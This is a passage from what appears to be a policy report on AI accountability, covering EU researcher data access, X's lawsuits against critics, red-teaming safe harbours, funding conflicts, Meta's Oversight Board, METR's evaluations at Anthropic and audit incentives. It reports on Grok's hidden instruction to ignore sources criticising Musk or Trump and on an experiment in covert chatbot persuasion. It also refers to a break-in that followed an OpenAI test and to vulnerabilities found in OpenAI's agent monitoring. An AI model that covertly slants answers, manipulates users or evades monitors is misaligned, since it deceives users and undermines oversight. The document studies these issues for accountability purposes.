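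The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle finds that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, although it was built into the platform, and that one report classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She asks whether Europe needed the ban on AI "nudification" tools that took effect in early December, or should have enforced its existing rules. Stronger enforcement of the DSA would have helped on X, but the law's risk duties apply to large platforms, so a ban is useful against small apps that make nudified images in private.

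The Star reports that SpaceX warned investors it might lose access to some markets because of the inquiries. The warning suggests that the company took the regulators seriously, at least as a financial risk, before most of them had reached a decision.

### Suing the people who count

CCDH had earlier reported that X was failing to remove hateful posts, and in 2023 X sued the group for breaking its terms of service by scraping (collecting posts automatically). X wanted compensation for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. Because it did not sue for defamation, it didn't have to prove that the reports were false. In March 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. California's anti-SLAPP law applied because X had sued its critic, unlike OpenAI, which had used subpoenas. X appealed.

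X also sued Media Matters, a liberal group that had found advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. By mid-2025 Media Matters had run up about $15 million in legal fees, according to *The New York Times*, and had laid off staff. The Federal Trade Commission then demanded its records, but a judge blocked the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation.

The American government has put pressure on such researchers in other ways. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans it accused of promoting censorship, including CCDH's British chief executive, Imran Ahmed. A few weeks later CCDH published its count of the Grok images.

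### A right to platform data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms and search engines. Under Article 40(4), they can ask for internal data, and a national authority vets the request. Under Article 40(12), they can ask the platform itself for data that is already public. In both cases the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, and applicants must be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them.

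On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Failures on data access accounted for €40 million, and the rest concerned X's blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the ruling bars platforms from charging prices that restrict research, refusing people access because of where they work or live, or banning scraping by contract. X had sued CCDH for allegedly breaching such a ban.

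Researchers can also go to court themselves. In February 2026 a Berlin appeal court ordered X to provide the data it had refused Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin group studying the Hungarian election. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who work for the organisations that brought the case, explain in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the court treated access as a right researchers hold personally, and let the group sue in Germany instead of Ireland, where litigation costs more. They also report the Commission's finding that X accepted only 4.7 per cent of requests. Other German courts don't have to follow the ruling.

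In July the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. X promised free access, faster decisions and an outside audit, and has six months to deliver them. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) that the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient.

Access to a platform's data may not be enough to audit it. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes a test of the research tools that Instagram and TikTok provide. Researchers set up fake accounts during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, recorded every post the apps showed them, and then requested the same posts through the official tools. Instagram's minimum follower requirement excluded 49 per cent of the posts. TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186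 pieces of information that its website sent to the user's browser. The missing items included labels showing that the platform had restricted a post. A platform could approve every researcher and still hide how it treats posts about itself, unless the auditor repeats this kind of comparison.

Data access for vetted researchers has been slow. By 19 May 2026 national authorities had received 49 applications, some of them about AI features, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The US government is also resisting. In September its Justice Department applied to support X's court challenge to the EU fine, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

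### Testing a model without permission

Researchers have no comparable right of access to AI models. Article 40 covers a chatbot only if it is part of a very large platform or search engine, as Grok arguably is on X. The EU's AI Act lets officials demand access, but independent academics can't use that power.

Anyone can test a public chatbot, but the company may close their account. The image company Midjourney suspended an artist, Reid Southen, who was showing that its model reproduced scenes from films. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposes that companies promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Companies would also promise not to suspend those people's accounts, with an independent body such as a university deciding who qualifies.

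A law would be stronger than a voluntary promise, which a company can easily withdraw. Since 2022, US prosecutors have had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main hacking law, but companies can still sue, and a test for political bias may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the ban on circumventing digital locks, because it thought the obstacles to that research came mostly from the companies' control of their platforms.

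Companies object that a safe harbour would protect criminals who call themselves researchers. Vetting researchers and requiring them to report flaws privately first would address much of this concern. The Grok case needs a further measure, because a researcher who checks whether a model will produce child abuse images may commit a crime if it does. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers make such checks. Neither a safe harbour nor the British proposal would give outsiders access to a model that a company hasn't released.

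### Newsrooms that sell to AI companies

AI companies pay publishers for the right to use their articles in training or in chatbots' answers. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that the *Journal* said could be worth more than $250 million over five years. OpenAI also has agreements with the *Financial Times*, *The Guardian* and Vox Media, and it paid for Axios to open newsrooms in four cities.

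*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles without permission, and the case was still pending in November 2026. Some publishers sue one AI company while licensing their work to another. The *Times* licenses its work to Amazon, and two News Corp companies sued the AI search firm Perplexity five months after News Corp's deal with OpenAI.

A publisher that has a deal with an AI company, or is suing one, has an interest in a company its reporters cover. A newspaper that expects its deal to be renewed has a reason to cover the company gently, while one that is suing benefits if the public thinks badly of the defendant.

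There seems to be no published study of whether these payments change coverage of AI. Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, less than two weeks before its parent company announced a licensing deal with OpenAI. The two sides must already have been negotiating, but this didn't prevent the story, and Vox now discloses the deal in articles about OpenAI. Still, one published story can't show whether editors dropped others.

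Research on advertising suggests that funders can influence news coverage. Beattie, Durante and colleagues found in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021) that American newspapers gave less coverage to car makers' safety recalls when those companies advertised with them more. Reuter and Zitzewitz found in *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006) that personal finance magazines favoured their advertisers' funds, while *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* did not. Large newspapers with many sources of income may therefore be better able to resist this influence, though AI licensing could come to provide a larger share of their income than any one advertiser does.

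Researchers could test whether a deal with an AI company affects an outlet's coverage of AI by measuring how critical that coverage was before and after the deal, then subtracting the change at similar outlets without deals. They would need to know when talks began as well as when the deal was announced, since an editor might soften coverage to win a contract.

### Universities and borrowed computers

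In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Abdalla and Abdalla traced the funding of AI professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could establish had received money from large technology companies. Academics also depend on companies for computing power. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. An academic who wants to study such a model often needs a company's permission, its machines or both. In October The News International reported that Google had granted European researchers access to its frontier models and $3 million of computing.

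Nobody knows whether the money changes what AI researchers conclude. The evidence is better in medicine, where a 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions than other studies. AI research differs in important ways. For example, a company that funds work on faster chips gains nothing from a biased answer. The risk of bias is greater in research on whether the company's products harm people, and greatest in the choice of topic, because nobody can examine a study that a professor decided not to propose.

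Donors can also affect a university without asking for anything. Joan Donovan, who studied online misinformation at Harvard, alleged in 2023 that the university had pushed her out to please donors connected with Meta. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative had pledged Harvard $500 million. Harvard denied her allegation, and outsiders can't tell what its administrators' motives were.

AI companies also run their own public debates. Cohen and Suzor describe how Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude, and how Meta tried citizens' assemblies. Participants can have real influence on the issues put to them, but the company chooses those issues. For example, an assembly on how a chatbot should discuss religion would not decide whether the company releases its next model.

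### When the chatbot is the news source

Chatbots answer questions about current events, including the conduct of the companies that make them. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI systems can shape the public preferences that are supposed to control them, a difficulty for any democracy that regulates AI.

In February 2025 users found a hidden instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. Users found the instruction because Grok would reveal it when asked, but a bias from training would have been harder to find.

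An experiment from November 2026 gives some idea of how much such steering could change people's views. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

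A company that secretly slanted its chatbot in its own favour might therefore gain little for the risk of being caught. But if 100 million people used the chatbot, the same one-point effect would mean a million of them changing sides. The effect could be smaller, because most people rarely ask about AI companies, or larger, because few people have firm opinions on subjects like incident reporting.

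Open persuasion looks far more powerful, but the 21 points came from arguments about a policy, not about the chatbot's maker. People might discount a chatbot that defended the company selling it, as they discount an advertisement. The experiment also didn't test omission. A chatbot asked about the Hugging Face break-in could give OpenAI's account accurately and leave out the criticism, and the user would see no argument to resist. Outsiders could check for such omissions by asking several companies' chatbots the same questions about each company and comparing the answers. This kind of testing is one practical use for a safe harbour.

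### Money with fewer strings

An endowment is the most complete protection against a funder who might withdraw. *The Guardian* belongs to the Scott Trust, which has a fund of more than £1 billion and exists to keep the newspaper independent. The paper has licensed its work to OpenAI, but the fund means it could survive without the deal. Endowments are expensive, since an institute that spends 4 per cent of its fund each year needs $250 million to support a budget of $10 million. The donor usually chooses the first trustees, who may then choose people like themselves. A fund that holds technology shares also gains when AI companies do. Governments can tax endowments, and in 2025 Congress raised the top rate on the investment income of rich American universities from 1.4 to 8 per cent.

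States can fund public-service media at arm's length. In Germany an independent commission works out how much the broadcasters need, and the state parliaments approve a fee that households pay. When one state blocked an increase in 2020, the Constitutional Court imposed it anyway. The United States tried to protect public broadcasting by approving its money two years in advance and channeling it through a separate corporation. In July 2025 Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved, and six months later the corporation's board voted to dissolve it. The German fee increase survived because a court could enforce it. But even when a broadcaster's budget is protected, a government that appoints its managers can still control it.

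A pooled fund collects money from companies or donors and lets someone else distribute it, so no newsroom negotiates with the company it covers. Google pays about C$100 million a year into such a fund for Canadian news publishers, and a separate organisation divides most of it according to how many journalists each publisher employs. The formula leaves little room for favouritism, but Google still has influence over the fund as a whole, because it agreed the amount with the government after threatening to remove news from its search results. Meta refused to pay and has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since 2023. A compulsory levy on AI companies would be harder to avoid, but politicians would set the rate and could threaten to lower it for a critical press. Donors can control a voluntary pool less visibly, by agreeing among themselves which subjects matter.

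Public computing would let academics study large models without asking a company for machines. California's SB 53 created a group to design such a service, called CalCompute, provided the legislature pays for it. The US National Science Foundation began a national pilot in 2024, relying partly on donated computing and software from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The people running a service that depends on donations may hesitate to approve a project that could embarrass a donor. Government funding carries risks too. In April 2025 the foundation began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, including some for research on misinformation. Scientists from outside the agency could allocate the computing time instead, and publish their reasons whenever they refused a project or ended one early.

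## Watchdogs paid by the companies they watch

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays for the Oversight Board, a private, court-like body that can overrule the company. The board has heard cases since October 2020, mostly from users who think Meta was wrong to remove a post or leave one up. No other technology company has given outsiders as much formal power over its decisions, and some people want AI companies to set up similar boards.

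### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta funds the Board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. It can't take the money back. The trustees formally appoint the Board's members and can remove them for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they vote in a case. Meta remains the only contributor and can decline to refill the trust, according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an article by one of the Board's founding members. Meta chose many of the first members, including the article's author. The Board now has 21 members and does its own recruiting.

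When the Board rules on a particular post, Meta must comply unless that would break the law. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules, but Meta only has to reply. In 2023 the Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but didn't suspend the accounts.

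In 2022 users sent the Board nearly 1.3 million appeals. It published decisions in 12 cases and overturned Meta's original decision in nine. The Board picks difficult cases that could affect many other users, so these results don't show how often Meta's decisions are wrong overall. By the Board's own count, it had made more than 300 recommendations by the end of 2025, and Meta had carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of them.

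Meta's Oversight Board can't fine the company or compel it to produce documents. The Board has authority because Meta has promised to obey its rulings and because it resembles a court. Its members sit in panels, invite public comments, cite human rights law and publish their reasons, so Meta would look bad if it ignored them. But Meta can obey every ruling about a post while keeping the practice that caused the mistake. It can also let the Board take some of the blame for unpopular decisions.

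The Board also depends on Meta for information. When it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and the company refused to answer seven. Later that year *The Wall Street Journal* used an employee's leaked documents to show that a programme called cross-check shielded millions of prominent users from normal enforcement. Meta had told the Board that the programme affected only a small number of decisions. The Board learned of the programme's scale from the newspaper and complained that Meta had not been "fully forthcoming".

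In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. This was the largest change to Meta's rules since the Board was created, but the Board had no power to stop or delay it. Three months later the Board said that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". The Board still overrules Meta on individual posts, and recently made Meta restore a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams.

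### Could AI companies copy it?

The founding member writing in Just Security thinks AI companies should create similar bodies without the Board's weaknesses. The new bodies would choose their own members, make binding decisions and act before harm occurs. Companies across the industry would pay into a common fund, so that no single company could cut its overseer's funding.

A watchdog paid by an AI company could work well for disputes between the company and its users. For example, the company might close a researcher's account because she tested its model. She could appeal to the watchdog, and if she won, the company could easily restore her account.

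A board like Meta's would work less well for decisions about training, testing and release. No user could have appealed against OpenAI's decision to continue the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because no user knew about it. Meta can restore a deleted post, but a company that has published a model's weights can't recall every copy. An AI oversight board would therefore need to see internal records and decide quickly, which Meta's Board has never had to do on that scale. A company that could withdraw from the arrangement would be most tempted to do so just before an expensive ruling.

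The article also suggests that the Board present its findings to Meta's directors and shareholders. Investors might then press the company to act, though their influence is limited because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators certify private organisations to settle disputes about content moderation, and these organisations don't need a platform's consent. The user chooses the organisation and pays little or nothing, while the platform pays most of the cost. A platform therefore can't reward a lenient organisation with more cases, though an organisation that wants more cases has some reason to favour users. The organisations' decisions aren't binding, so in that respect they are weaker than Meta's Board.

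Anthropic instead has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trust has five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, who hold special shares that let them elect some of the company's directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic picked the first trustees, who choose their successors. Directors can replace a chief executive or stop a release, so the trust can influence decisions that would never reach an appeals body. But it doesn't hear complaints or publish rulings, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's former board also had great formal power, and it lost most of its members after trying to use that power.

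### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted every frontier developer to do this. The evaluators would check whether each company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

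On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving this access to METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work. According to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), they can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can, however, make them redact sensitive information.

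OpenAI has given METR at least temporary access. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This work was useful, but the access wasn't permanent. Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also worked with METR on pilot risk assessments, but these too fall short of what Amodei proposed.

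Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what the company thinks evaluators need, including expertise and independence. Anthropic says they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It also names the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio as evaluators, and says it is in early discussions with Hugging Face.

Two of these choices do poorly on the independence test. Accenture formed a business group with Anthropic in 2025 to sell services based on Claude, so a harsh evaluation could hurt its sales. Nvidia, which bought Hugging Face in September, had agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and sells it chips. These ties don't prove that either company has softened a finding, but an accounting firm with similar ties to a client would struggle to qualify as that client's independent auditor.

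METR has fewer financial ties to the companies. Donations provide most of its funding, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. It takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, but AI companies give it free use of their models. Its main weakness is that it needs the companies' permission to do its work. If a company withdraws access, donors can't restore it the way they could replace a lost fee.

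*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too small and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The newsletter also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit.

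Gyges is right about authority. A bank supervisor works for a public agency, and the bank can't cancel her access because it dislikes her report. METR once cautioned that it had never claimed to audit anyone or provide meaningful oversight. But the argument about social ties is weaker than it seems, because METR has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI, which METR thought had too small a sample and poorly designed questions.

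### What Anthropic redacted

METR's most detailed assessment of Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If AI systems do more to build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. The evaluators, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

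METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

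That reason is serious, because a description of which methods save the most research time would be valuable to competitors, and publishing it could worsen the race that worries METR. But the same reason could justify hiding almost anything important about how a laboratory works. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

The agreement gave METR some protection by letting it say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, the researchers reported that OpenAI had removed little that mattered to their conclusions.

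Anthropic's reason for not publishing the full assessment, that it could help other developers, does not apply to a regulator that reads it in confidence and keeps it secure. The EU's AI Office can already demand the documents it needs to check a company's compliance. California's SB 53 requires companies to provide only summaries of their own risk assessments.

METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates of the speed-up from AI. Anthropic's public risk report in August put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below double and added that the true figure could plausibly be more than double. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators.

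The public statement left out how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold, though it wasn't false. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, so METR's review may not have caused the announcement.

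### The auditors of Gujarat

METR doesn't charge Anthropic, but many auditors charge the companies they check, and from 2028 Illinois will require AI developers to hire auditors. The best evidence on whether this arrangement works comes from an experiment involving factories in India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

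In the state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client.

The economists worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the trial changed several things at once:

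- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust). Repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. In the reformed group, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

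A simple model shows why the old system failed. Let *f* be the future fees an auditor expects to lose by telling the truth, *q* the chance that someone catches a false report, and *L* what the auditor loses if caught. Lying pays when

*f* > *q* × *L*.

If the client chooses the auditor and nobody repeats the measurements, *f* is large and *q* is close to zero. Random assignment makes *f* small, because the client can't reward the auditor with more work. Re-checks raise *q*. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the reformed group got all of them.

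Much of this would be easy to apply to an AI law. Illinois could charge every large developer a fee, assign auditors from an approved list instead of letting developers hire their own, and have a second team repeat part of each audit.

The comparison works only for things an auditor can check. Soot has a legal limit, and two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. Two honest evaluators could study the same model and disagree, so a re-check with a different result wouldn't show that the first evaluator had been careless.

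Many company promises are also too vague to audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step, so an auditor couldn't say they had broken a commitment by skipping it. Some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. The scores cover only what the documents promised, not how the companies behaved, so a company with a poor score might still be careful in practice.

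An auditor could still check whether a company ran the tests it promised, preserved its logs or answered an alert within an hour. Such checks might have caught several of the problems that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

Gujarat's approach is harder to apply to AI for two other reasons. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, whereas only a few companies train frontier models and few outsiders know how to evaluate them. A randomly assigned evaluator might lack the skills or work closely with a rival. Gujarat's regulator could also shut down a factory, which gave owners a reason to cut pollution once auditors began reporting honestly. An accurate report on an AI company may change nothing unless it reaches someone with similar power.

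### A market for regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes requiring AI companies to buy regulation from sellers approved by the government. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the system would regulate. They first published the idea in 2019.

The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars. It would then license several private regulators, either businesses or non-profits, and every company in the market would have to sign up with one. The private regulators would write the technical rules, monitor their customers and impose penalties. They would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check whether they achieved the required results.

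Hadfield and Clark think this would solve two problems. Governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, so they tend to leave the details to industry. But industry then makes choices about acceptable risk that elected governments should make.

Companies already pay outsiders for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Under the proposal, a government worried about biological weapons, for example, could require high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make certain toxins. A group of experts would license the red-teaming firms they judged able to provide that confidence, and each developer would have to hire one. The experts would keep reviewing the firms' methods and could revoke a licence.

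*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) compares this with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve FINRA's rules. But FINRA has no competitors, so brokers can't leave it for a more lenient regulator.

### Shopping for a lenient regulator

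Suppose 12 AI developers must each pay $3 million a year to one of three licensed regulators. If all three are equally strict, each has four customers and earns $12 million. Then one regulator replaces its two-month test with a one-week test that misses many dangers. Six developers switch to it to release their models sooner. It now has ten customers and earns $30 million. Its two rivals, left with one customer each, have a strong reason to relax their own tests.

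Whether this pays depends on the chance of losing the licence. Ignore costs, and suppose the regulator's owners discount future income at 10 per cent a year. Staying strict is worth

$12 million / 0.10 = $120 million.

If the government has a yearly chance *p* of catching the lenient regulator and closing it, being lenient is worth about

$30 million / (0.10 + *p*).

That comes to $200 million if *p* is 5 per cent, so being lenient is more profitable, but only $100 million if *p* is 20 per cent, so being strict is. The two are equally profitable when *p* is 15 per cent. Owners who want their money back sooner are harder to deter. At a discount rate of 20 per cent, the government would need a 30 per cent chance of catching the regulator each year.

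Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger and want governments to audit the private regulators, test their methods and suspend or revoke licences. Governments could also limit each regulator's share of the market, which would stop the lenient regulator in the example from gaining six customers. Competing regulators would have a reason to report one another. Hadfield also proposes rules against conflicts of interest. She argues that private regulators would probably be no easier to capture than public ones, because a private regulator that loses its licence loses all its customers.

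That argument depends on the government being willing to revoke a licence. If all three regulators relaxed their tests, closing them would leave 12 developers unregulated. After Arthur Andersen's collapse left only four large accounting firms, American prosecutors settled a tax fraud case against one of them, KPMG, in 2005 instead of risking its collapse too. The frontier AI industry might be too small to support even three regulators. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition could fail for this reason, and that their model can't make up for a lack of political will.

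Measuring results is also much easier for common accidents than for rare disasters. A government can soon see whether the driverless cars overseen by one regulator crash more often than those overseen by another. If no terrorist uses a model to make a toxin this year, that doesn't show that the red-teaming was good. The government would have to judge how the red-teaming was done, which takes much of the expertise that the proposal was meant to make less necessary.

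In Europe, medical device manufacturers choose and pay a private, government-approved "notified body" to check their products. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010 during their own inspection. The EU later required notified bodies to make unannounced visits.

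The Gujarat experiment suggests a compromise. Developers could choose a regulator, preserving competition over cost and methods, while the government randomly assigned another licensed firm to repeat some of its tests. All developers would pay for the re-checks through a levy. In the example, this would make the lenient regulator more likely to be caught without requiring the government to do all the testing.

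### California's voluntary version

SB 813, a 2025 California bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, adopted part of this idea. Under the bill, the attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that obtained it would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill stalled in the state senate.

SB 813 was closer to Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which also offers legal protection in return for certification. Hadfield and Clark would instead make every company buy regulation. A voluntary scheme is easier to pass because companies get something for joining. But the lawsuit defence would make lenient certifiers even more attractive, since a developer could save the cost of strict tests and avoid paying some of the people its product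 harmed. Those people would then find it harder to show in court that the certifier had missed something.
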